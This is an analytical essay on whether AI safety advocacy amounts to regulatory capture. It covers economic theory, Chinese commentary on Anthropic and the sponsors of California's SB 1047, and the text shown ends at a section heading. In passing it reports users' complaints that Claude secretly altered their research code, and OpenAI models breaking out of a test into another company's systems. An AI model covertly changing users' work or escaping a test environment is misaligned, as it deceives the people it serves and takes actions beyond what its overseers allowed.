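# AI labs and independent AI safety groups in Chinese readings of regulatory capture

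## What is a capture reading, and what would count against one?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or part of it, shapes rules to serve its own interest over the public's. A capture reading interprets a policy demand as a means to its backers' commercial advantage. The idea of capture comes from economics and has become a common charge in the argument over artificial intelligence (AI). Critics accuse AI companies that ask for safety rules of trying to burden their competitors, and accuse campaigners who ask for the same rules of doing the companies' work. Some Chinese commentators and several American writers see Western calls for AI safety rules as a way for leading American companies to protect their market position.

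A capture reading is a claim about particular people who want particular rules, so it can be wrong. The main test case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. Safety nonprofits sponsored it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. That split is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture charge, though perhaps not with every version. The reasons depend on who the parties are and what economists mean by capture.

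### The parties

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete with one another, but older technology companies own parts of some of them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed Microsoft among OpenAI's investors and Alphabet, Google's parent, among Anthropic's. Trade associations such as TechNet lobby for many companies at once, so a member can keep quiet while its association opposes a bill. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz hold shares in many young companies and have reason to dislike costs that fall on newcomers. Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Meta did this with its Llama models, which made it both a frontier lab and an open-weight developer.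 The French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek have done it too.

Independent safety groups are nonprofits that campaign or do research on AI risk, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. "Independent" here means only that no lab owns or runs them. Some may still have ties to a lab through their donors or staff.

### Why a firm might want a rule

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes the line to argue against AI-specific statutes and gives the usual explanation. A handful of firms each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, so they will pay for lawyers, lobbyists and experts. The cost to the public is spread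 across so many people that few voters find it worth resisting. Agencies also lack their own expertise and turn to the industry for it.

Regulatory capture can happen with or without bribery. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens with the US agency for offshore drilling, which, before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, took meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies it oversaw. But honest officials can also be captured if the only people who meet them, and the only people who understand the machinery, work for the industry.

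The usual explanation for why a firm would ask for a rule that costs it money is that its competitors would find the same expense harder to bear. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs." An incumbent gains from such a rule only if what it wins from weakened rivals exceeds its own compliance cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year in audits and paperwork. Alpha, a large lab, can easily afford that. Beta, a small competitor, makes a profit of $15 million a year, so the rule makes it unprofitable and it leaves the market. Alpha takes over Beta's customers and earns $35 million a year from them, because it can serve them more cheaply than Beta could. After paying its own compliance costs, Alpha is $15 million a year better off, so it has a commercial reason to ask for the rule.

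Small changes in the figures undo the result. If Beta makes $400 million a year, it pays and remains in the market, and Alpha gains nothing from the $20 million it spent. If two large labs divide Beta's customers equally, each spends $20 million to gain $17.5 million, and so loses $2.5 million. If the rule applies only to developers of Alpha's size, Beta pays nothing, and Alpha may lose customers to it.

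An incumbent gains from a rule when D, the profit the rule diverts to it from rivals, exceeds C, its own cost of compliance. C includes only new costs, so a lab that already runs the tests a bill would require has a C near zero and gains from almost any burden on a rival. The calculation also depends on what would happen without the rule. A lab that expects a harsher law next year may back a mild one now, at a loss, without considering its rivals.

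For AI, the size of D is open to dispute. Vipra and Korinek wrote for the Brookings Institution, which discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. They found that the cost of training and the scarcity of talent, data and computing power already pushed the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, while competition behind the frontier was intense. If that is right, compliance costs add little to the obstacles facing a would-be frontier lab, and a rule could seriously hurt only smaller and open-weight rivals.

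For open-weight developers, the main difficulty may be control over their models rather than money. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that they often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. They therefore could not meet a duty to guarantee those safeguards, however much they spent. Ball also points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This seems a better reason to suspect an entry barrier than the claim that paperwork keeps start-ups from training frontier models.

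### Bootleggers and Baptists

Raising rivals' costs is a theory about firms. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the part campaigners play, using an example from the American South. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they did better business when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups did not have to meet, pay or like each other for the laws to pass.

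The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this scheme to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Calling advocates Baptists in Yandle's sense grants that they are sincere and doesn't imply that the bootleggers control them. The scheme also requires bootleggers, meaning firms that profit from the rule and back it or at least let it through. If the firms that supposedly profit are lobbying to kill the rule, the alliance is missing its bootleggers.

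### Capture by weakening

In entry-barrier capture, firms seek strict rules because the rules burden their rivals more. In weakening capture, firms use their influence to block, delay or dilute rules that would bind them. A lab's opposition to a bill counts against entry-barrier capture, at least for that lab and that bill, and is what we would expect under weakening capture. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* treats the industry's campaign against SB 1047 as weakening capture, describing it as an all-out effort against a narrow bill. But opposition does not prove weakening capture, since a company may be right that a bill is bad.

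*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported 17 interviews with AI policy experts on which form of capture worries people close to American policymaking. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. This excludes bad laws that no company sought and successful lobbying for good laws. They observe that most commentators on AI use the word only in Stigler's narrower sense, for incumbents who want strict rules to keep newcomers out.

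The first author held the interviews online in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with congressional staffers, one serving and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most at the time.

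Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers see as the problem and which remedies they consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, from private meetings to salon dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, through research funding and access to computing power, came up in 10, and information management, mostly withholding facts about models and training data, in 9. The status of company executives and engineers came up in 7, and influence on the media also came up in 7.

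Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had no position to defend, an argument that weakens as sales grow. A former congressional staffer did describe something close to raising rivals' costs, saying that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does because this forces competitors up to its level and spares it new expense.

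These are opinions from a small, non-random sample, and the interviews came before the main fight over SB 1047. The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it worked. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against quoting them as if they did. Still, the pattern counts against treating capture and strict regulation as the same thing.

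Later work has not settled the matter. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public written comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than others, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were swamping officials with technical material. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture, though private meetings leave no comparable public record.

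The older worry about incumbents persists in Metcalf's 2025 paper on AI safety and capture, in *AI & Society*, which argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues that powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and details the harms and injustices that captured rules could cause. This argument about what could happen is a good reason to look hard at any safety bill, but showing that an incumbent had captured a particular bill would require evidence about that bill.

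Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use the language of safety against oversight. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which itself works on AI safety, so the suspicion exists inside the field as well as outside it. They borrow the legal scholar Wu's distinction between avoidance, in which a firm uses technology to take its conduct outside a law's reach, and change, in which it tries to alter the law itself. Encryption and synthetic data can serve avoidance, because they let a company argue that data protection law does not cover what it does. Safety evaluations, open model releases and alignment techniques can serve change.

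The argument about evaluations, the tests that labs run for dangerous capabilities, is circular. A lab says its evaluations are rigorous enough to detect when a model becomes dangerous, so a voluntary promise to act on the results should be sufficient. It also says the science of evaluation is young, so binding rules should wait for more research. That research, some of which the labs fund, then makes the evaluations look more rigorous and the voluntary promise more adequate.

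Yew and Judge find parts of this in the companies' statements. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in a 2023 response to a request for comment. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic cited the newness of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google had asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final Act exempts it in many cases.

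Yew and Judge say that the safety techniques may well do what their makers promise. Their evidence is mostly what companies wrote, and a sincere engineer and a cynical lobbyist could have written the same sentences. Their argument separates two claims that a capture reading tends to combine. A commentator may be right that a lab uses safety talk for its own ends but wrong that its aim is more regulation.

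### Four hypotheses

If a critic takes a lab's support for a bill as proof of capture, and its opposition as a cover for capture, nothing the lab does could count against the reading. A fair test requires the critic to state in advance what would. At least four accounts of how labs and safety groups relate seem worth distinguishing. The groups may act for the labs, so that both represent one incumbent interest. The two may be separate coalitions that want different things. They may form a bootleggers-and-Baptists alliance, backing the same rule for different reasons. Or one lab may side with the safety groups against the other labs.

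| Evidence | One incumbent interest | Two separate coalitions | Bootleggers and Baptists | One lab with the advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Labs, or groups that labs direct | Safety groups, without the labs | Safety groups; labs may stay in the background | Safety groups, perhaps with help from one lab |
| Positions | Labs and groups support the bill | Groups support it; labs, investors and trade associations oppose it | Groups support it loudly; labs support it or let it pass | Groups and one lab support it; other labs oppose it |
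| Amendments | Labs ask for duties that rivals cannot easily meet, and groups agree | Labs ask for fewer or later duties, and groups resist or concede | Groups defend the principle; labs adjust the details in their own favour | One lab asks for duties close to its current practice; other labs ask for cuts |
| Money | Labs pay for the sponsors and the campaign | The two sides have different donors | Different donors, or lab gifts without control | One lab, its staff or its investors fund the bill's side; other labs fund the opposition |

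Sponsorship does little to distinguish these accounts, because a safety group could be the sponsor under any of them. Positions distinguish them better, provided that taking the position involves some sacrifice. Wei and colleagues report that many companies which favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and a congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. One therefore has to compare a lab's supportive statement with what its lobbyists and trade associations were doing in the same weeks.

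Amendments are probably the best evidence of the four, since they show what a party would change if it could. A lab that asks lawmakers to exempt small developers gives up the advantage that entry-barrier capture is supposed to bring. A request for a licence that only large companies could obtain would suggest entry-barrier capture. A request for weaker enforcement against everyone fits weakening capture and leaves the lab's rivals no worse off.

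Money is the easiest evidence to misread. The former congressional staffer in the interview study said that companies may fund academics who already agree with them, without paying anyone to change their mind. A donation from a lab or its investors is therefore weak evidence that the recipient is insincere. It may still determine which sincere people have the staff and time to take part in policy discussions. Control is a stronger sign than funding: who picks the group's leaders, who can veto its positions, and whether it has ever opposed its donors on something that mattered to them.

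The strongest evidence against an entry-barrier reading of a particular bill would be a combination of labs spending money to defeat it, those labs proposing amendments that reduce the burden on small rivals or on everyone, and sponsors getting their funds and instructions from sources other than the labs. Such evidence would not refute a charge of weakening capture, and might well support it.

None of this shows motive directly, and benefit is a poor guide to it. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. A company can gain from a rule it fought if the rule turns out to hurt its competitors more. A campaigner can support a rule that happens to enrich a company. The head of a lab can sincerely fear the technology and also expect to benefit from regulation.

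A company that backs a bill that disadvantages it in some way may still be acting out of self-interest. It may want "to look good", as one interviewee put it, or to embarrass a competitor whose conduct is unpopular. This applies to Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded lab, as much as to OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some charges of capture, including Andreessen Horowitz's, because they seem to serve the interests of the companies that make them. They also cite a study of Boston's ride-for-hire trade, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

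## How do Chinese writers present AI safety as a company interest?

In June 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovation Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published two analyses of Anthropic, two days apart. Yao Xu and Guo Borui wrote the first, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*. Yao and four colleagues wrote the second, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* Both are English versions, for foreign readers, of posts on the Chinese platform WeChat. They make the regulatory capture argument more fully and less abusively than the press commentary of the following months.

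### Testing as a cost for rivals

Yao and Guo start from "Policy on the AI Exponential", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 11 June. Amodei wanted AI rules modelled on aviation safety. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks.

Yao and Guo argue that Anthropic has long used safety to distinguish itself in the market. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, it already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews, which would be part of the cost of complying with a testing law. Such a law would therefore change little for Anthropic, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers would have to find the money and computing power to comply. Anthropic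 would then face weaker competition, and its past spending on safety would become a market advantage.

This is the theory of raising rivals' costs, in the case where the incumbent's own costs barely rise. The incumbent need not be acting in bad faith. Yao and Guo grant that testing would help with technical risks, and they say safety claims and commercial interests are "not necessarily in opposition".

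Yao and Guo's argument is weak on who would pay for the tests. They quote Amodei's condition that the rule apply only above a compute threshold, but then count start-ups and universities among those it would hurt, without saying how many of them train models that large. A university laboratory below the threshold would owe nothing. Yao and Guo also don't estimate what a test would cost. Their argument is stronger for open-weight companies that already train very large models, and for the smaller firms that Ball warned a fixed threshold may eventually cover.

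Anthropic's own cost is also unlikely to be so low. On 12 June, the day after Amodei's essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order was an export control and was not based on a safety test. Still, a company that asks for a regulator with power over releases is inviting a similar risk to its revenue. Yao and Guo describe the damage at length as a warning to companies that tie themselves to the state, but they do not subtract it from the gains they expect Anthropic to make from regulation.

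Yao and Guo make two further arguments that do not depend on the cost of testing. First, they think details in Amodei's essay help turn Anthropic's reputation for safety into an asset that investors can price before a share listing. The essay mentioned the company's support for state transparency laws (SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois) and praised its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on management. Second, they interpret Anthropic's response to the government about Fable 5 as an effort to limit harm to its reputation at a sensitive time. When the government raised a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other companies' models had the same capability.

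The other argument is political. Amodei proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons at home, but not abroad. Yao and Guo see this proposal and his support for tighter chip export controls as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. They may be right, but a company can seek a government's favour without seeking a rule that hurts its competitors.

### The pause and the share listing

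The second analysis relies heavily on dates. In late May 2026 Anthropic completed a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation. On 1 June it filed confidentially for a share listing. On 4 June it published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. The report said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

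Yao and colleagues begin by saying that a company needs a story that sets it apart before it lists. Anthropic's story is safety, and they call it "commercially understandable" that the company would strengthen that story before a listing. They add that the report's evidence of danger was also evidence of skill. The report disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code, and that an unreleased model had made code run 52 times faster in an optimisation task. Investors are likely to see a technical lead in figures that a regulator may find alarming.

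The proposal also required little of Anthropic. The company said that pausing alone would accomplish much less, so it wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to pause together, with effective verification. Yao and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to verify such a pause, since a lab can train models unseen in a private data centre. They find Anthropic's own willingness to slow down vague, and note that it released two advanced models within the week.

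Some Chinese writers, citing unnamed analysts, say that a pause, if it happened, would raise barriers to new entrants and prolong Anthropic's lead. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether the company wanted to freeze the competition in place or to slow its rivals and gain room for itself.

The argument about capability figures is persuasive within its limits, but the claim about barriers is less so and conflicts with another part of the same analysis. A pause would protect Anthropic's position only if it also bound the companies close behind, and Yao and colleagues say that a pause could not reach the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source communities that work on AI. If so, those developers could keep working and gain on the leading labs while those labs paused.

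Yao and colleagues also note that Amodei did not sign a 2023 open letter asking all labs to stop training models more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered over 30,000 signatures. They contrast his absence with his company's initiative in 2026, when it had a high valuation to defend.

The contrast is fair, but it is weak evidence of a motive. The 2023 letter asked for an immediate halt, whereas Anthropic asked for the means to arrange one later. Amodei may also have changed his mind as the models improved. The listing might explain why Anthropic came round to the idea of a pause, but it cannot explain why Amodei began to warn of catastrophe, because he did so before the listing. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported that in May 2023 he signed a Center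 for AI Safety statement comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear war and pandemics. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed it too.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is a harder test of the idea that safety serves a company's interests. Early in 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government told its agencies to stop using the company's technology and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Yao and colleagues treat the restrictions as a "protective layer" around the company's military work and the dispute as something it can use to build its brand. They have some grounds for this, because the restrictions mainly protect people in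 the United States, and Yao and colleagues cite press reports that the National Security Agency kept using an Anthropic model and that company engineers helped it design offensive cyber operations.

Another article on the same Fudan site gives Anthropic more credit for its costly refusal. In *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), Cai and Wang (2026) write that Anthropic objected because of humanitarian concerns and company principles, and that Trump took the refusal as a challenge to his power. The name of the second author, Wang Yibo, also appears on the pause analysis. So writers around one centre do not always treat Anthropic's conduct as mere marketing.

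### Omission or conflation?

Both Fudan analyses distinguish between the American labs. Yao and Guo write almost entirely about Anthropic and mention OpenAI mainly as the maker of a model that Anthropic used for comparison. Yao and colleagues show the labs in conflict. They report that Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". They also describe a document, issued two days before the pause report, in which OpenAI said that elected governments, not any single company or interest group, should decide the pace of AI development.

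Chinese writers also quote American critics outside the labs. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its position and suppress cheaper open-source models. The researcher Gary Marcus called the pause report a "bait and switch" because its evidence concerned programming tools that still worked under human supervision. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, argued that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world that self-improving AI would need. Marcus and LeCun were disputing the danger, not saying who would profit from a rule.

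Both analyses mostly leave out the independent safety groups. Yao and Guo repeat Amodei's claim that Anthropic helped pass the three state laws, but do not mention the nonprofits that worked for such bills. Yao and colleagues name the Future of Life Institute and distinguish its letter from Anthropic's proposal, but they do not ask what such groups want or whether those groups have ever fought the labs over a law. Neither analysis mentions SB 1047.

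Yao and Guo omit the nonprofits' support for the laws, but they don't conflate the nonprofits with Anthropic. They neither claim outright that the nonprofits act for the company nor openly credit it with the campaigners' work. They took their account of the laws from a company essay in which Amodei was advertising Anthropic's part. Still, readers need to know who else wanted a law, because those who know only that Anthropic supported it will find it easier to believe that it was written for Anthropic's benefit.

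Yao and colleagues test the independence of one body, the Anthropic Research Institute, which the company set up in March 2026. The institute presents itself as working in the public interest, but they point out that its money and agenda come from Anthropic. The test is sensible, and they could have applied it to the outside groups too, but they use it only on this part of the company.

### From Anthropic to "the giants"

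Two long Chinese press articles for domestic readers also focus on Anthropic, but their central issue is open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter supporting such models. OpenAI and Google also signed it, but Anthropic did not.

In *Anthropic之恶* ("The Evil of Anthropic"), published that September on the technology news site TMTPost, Wang Hanxing calls safety a commercial weapon. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open-weight models threaten its prices. Wang argues that if politicians come to associate open models with crime and danger, policy will turn against those models without Anthropic asking for a ban. Business customers will then have fewer alternatives, Anthropic's revenue will look more secure, and its shares will be worth more. Wang cites estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end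 of 2025 to over $60 billion, and that its gross margin may exceed 80 percent before training costs and payments to sales partners.

Wang identifies the threatened profit better than Yao and Guo do. Wang's example of a competitor is the Chinese company Moonshot AI, not a university laboratory. Moonshot was reportedly negotiating to sell Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, through the three largest American cloud providers. A testing rule or a restriction on Chinese models could directly affect those sales.

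Wang is less convincing on intent. Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Wang reports this denial but treats it as a sign of how clever the strategy is, so nothing Amodei said could count against the charge. Wang also cites several unnamed insiders who said that Anthropic was lobbying the government to restrict open models. Documents from that lobbying would be far better evidence than the tone of Amodei's essays.

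Wang closes with an older case. AT&T, the American telephone company, once forbade customers to connect a device called the Carterfone, saying it had to protect the network. In 1968 the federal regulator found that the device did no harm and called the ban discriminatory. The comparison is a good one, but it depends on a finding of fact, since the regulator first had to decide whether the danger was real.

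*奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸* (She Zongming, 2026), a July commentary on the news portal ifeng, urges Anthropic to turn to open source. She Zongming compares the company to a maker of safes that shouts about thieves in the street and lobbies the authorities to weld shut every door without one of its safes. The article accepts that a company may keep its own models closed but objects to its using the state against other people's models. It also reports that Amodei wanted all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, to be tested for cyberattack, biological risk and alignment. She Zongming thinks that requiring such tests, together with chip controls and action against distillation (training one model on another's answers), would amount to an AI version of the American restrictions on Huawei.

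She Zongming also examines the self-interest of companies that favour open models, which few writers on this subject do. According to the article, Nvidia favours them because they sell its chips, Microsoft because they bring customers to its cloud, and Meta because they attract developers. The article also says OpenAI praised open models in public while lobbying in Washington for limits on Chinese ones. It distinguishes clearly between the firms but does not discuss safety nonprofits.

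*AGI的胆小者游戏* (2026) ("AGI's Game of Chicken") most clearly claims that warnings serve the American labs' shared interests. It is a September column on the business site Huxiu by a writer who signs as Tang Erseng. Tang begins by noting that both Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of human extinction and asking governments to step in. Investors doubted that the large technology companies could keep paying for AI hardware. The price of a token, the unit of text for which labs charge, had fallen by more than half from its peak, and only programming brought in large revenue. Selling twice as many tokens at half the price earns the same revenue, but the extra tokens cost money to produce, so profit falls.

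Tang guesses that the labs wanted an AI version of the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, so that they could spend less without admitting that their business did not make financial sense. This mechanism differs from entry-barrier capture because it saves money for companies that are tired of racing one another. It requires the leading labs to share an interest, so Tang has reason to treat them as a single group.

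Tang's argument assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both postponed their listings. Two days later, Wang said that OpenAI had ruled out listing that year but Anthropic was pressing ahead. A later Huxiu article from the account Dongcha Beating, *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), reports that Anthropic listed in November. The article is about users' complaints that Claude had secretly altered their research code.

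It also comes closest to treating a lab and the safety movement as one. It links Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and renames the movement "effective exclusion". It argues that a San Francisco elite uses talk of humanity's welfare to excuse keeping others out. That may be a fair complaint about the company's culture, but a shared philosophy does not show that outside campaigners work for Anthropic.

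In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li 2026), written for foreign readers, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, describes power in the hands of "a few tech giants". Li complains that Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected governments and companies, creating an "exclusive AI club", and says this concentration of power led Americans to call for stronger regulation. Li presents regulation as a check on the tech giants, whereas a regulatory capture reading would present it as serving their interests.

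Chinese officials also presented AI safety as an American national interest. After Amodei called in September for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", and the Commerce Ministry, answering American accusations about distillation, said that the United States was trying to monopolize the industry. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported all three. These responses accuse the United States of trying to contain China, which could be true even if every American lab lost money from the policy.

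Other Chinese writers take the risk more seriously. In April 2026 the state news agency Xinhua asked whether Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were "fear marketing" meant to raise the company's valuation. China Review News Agency carried the report as *AI模型“克勞德神話”風波背後有商業算計？*. The report compared Anthropic's claims with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, which is a better way to judge a warning than asking who profits from it. The institute found that Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, but warned that its simulated networks lacked the defences of real ones.

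Yu Gu (2026), in *AI越狱、硅谷慌了，人类到底在害怕什么？*, discussed a July petition in which 1,346 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI's models had just broken out of a test and into another company's systems, and Yu Gu thought it entirely reasonable to build countermeasures.

Cai and Wang describe something closer to weakening capture, though they do not use the term. They note that technology companies funded Trump, that former executives took government posts, and that his second administration loosened constraints on the industry. In their account, Trump is in charge and brings the companies into his pursuit of power.

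### What the Chinese writers take from Ng and Sacks

Chinese writers who present AI safety as a company interest take much of their argument from American critics. Yao and colleagues give Sacks's argument and identify him as a presidential adviser. She Zongming calls him a venture investor and quotes his remark that the whole technology industry except Anthropic supported open-source AI. Both descriptions are true, and a reader needs both to weigh what he says. China Review News Agency also carried the attack by Altman, who heads Anthropic's main competitor. When several Chinese texts repeat the same few American critics, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

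Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made the best-known version of the accusation in 2023. He told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source." According to TechNewsWorld, he also called that fear a weapon for lobbyists. He names no company in the quoted remark, so anyone can apply it to whichever lab is in the news.

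Ng's earlier, broader remark would suit the Chinese argument well, but the one clear use of Ng is by She Zongming, who cites a later and narrower one. In the 2026 dispute over the letter, Ng said that a company need not open its own models but should not stop others from opening theirs. He was objecting to restrictions on open models and did not say that the extinction warnings are insincere.

Ng himself treats campaigners as a target separate from the AI labs. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* he writes that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, and he criticises organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI.

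The Chinese press reports defences of AI labs' safety concerns as well as accusations of self-interest. ifeng's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), an account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, quotes Vishal Misra of Columbia University, who said that public fear gives Anthropic leverage to obtain favourable rules. It also quotes Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who called the concern about releasing frontier models real and widely shared.

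### How the texts treat the actors

In the table, "merges" means that a writer attributes the same interest to different actors, "omits" means that a writer leaves out the independent safety groups, and "separates" means that a writer distinguishes between actors. A text can separate the firms and still omit the safety groups.

| Text | Readers | Main target | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and Guo | Foreign (translated) | Anthropic | Omits the groups |
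| Yao and colleagues | Foreign (translated) | Anthropic | Separates the labs; names one group but omits its part in lawmaking |
| Wang Hanxing | Chinese | Anthropic | Separates the firms; omits the groups |
| She Zongming | Chinese | Anthropic | Separates the firms; omits the groups |
| Huxiu, Tang Erseng | Chinese | Anthropic and OpenAI | Merges the two labs |
| Huxiu, Dongcha Beating | Chinese | Anthropic and effective altruism | Partly merges a lab with a movement |
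| Li | Foreign | "A few tech giants" | Merges the firms; omits the groups |
| China Review News Agency | Chinese | Anthropic | Separates company claims from government tests |
| Yu Gu | Chinese | None | Separates the staff petition from a bill in Congress; no capture reading |
| Cai and Wang | Chinese | The Trump administration | Separates Anthropic from the government; no capture reading |

These ten texts, all from 2026, are too few to show how common the capture reading is in China. Yao Xu contributed to two of them. The two Fudan analyses and Li's article address foreigners, and may be more restrained than what their authors would write for Chinese readers. Huxiu, ifeng and TMTPost carried pieces by smaller accounts and outside commentators, whose opinions are not necessarily those of the sites.

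## Who drafted, backed and fought SB 1047?

In 2024 three nonprofits asked California for a law on the most powerful AI models, and most of the largest AI companies either opposed it or asked for a weaker one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

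### The sponsors

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside organisations that propose or formally back it. News reports often call the legislator the sponsor, which obscures the outside groups' role. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

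The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Press reports said the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped draft the bill. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier lab, on safety. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in *The Nation* that supports the bill, says AI developers gave extensive input.

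The sponsors wanted the bill for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety wrote about catastrophe. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, told the Senate committee that the bill would write into law practices that the leading companies already followed. Economic Security California Action worried about monopoly. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, and it wanted them to publish their prices and stop favouring some customers over others. The draft at that time contained such a rule. In a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener called it one of the bill's "pro-competition aspects", because it would give start-ups a better chance of getting computing power.

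The Future of Life Institute, one of the bill's supporters, raised the risk of regulatory capture. It told the Senate committee that large companies might gain influence over CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill would set up, if the cluster relied on their donations. The institute also wanted mandatory outside audits, arguing that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework".

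The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), another staff analysis, lists 39 supporters as of June, counting the sponsors. They include AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, small AI companies, a few investment firms, student societies and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, would support the bill only with changes. No frontier lab is listed under its own name as a supporter or opponent. In the first half of the year, the labs mostly left the public argument to their trade associations.

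### What the bill required

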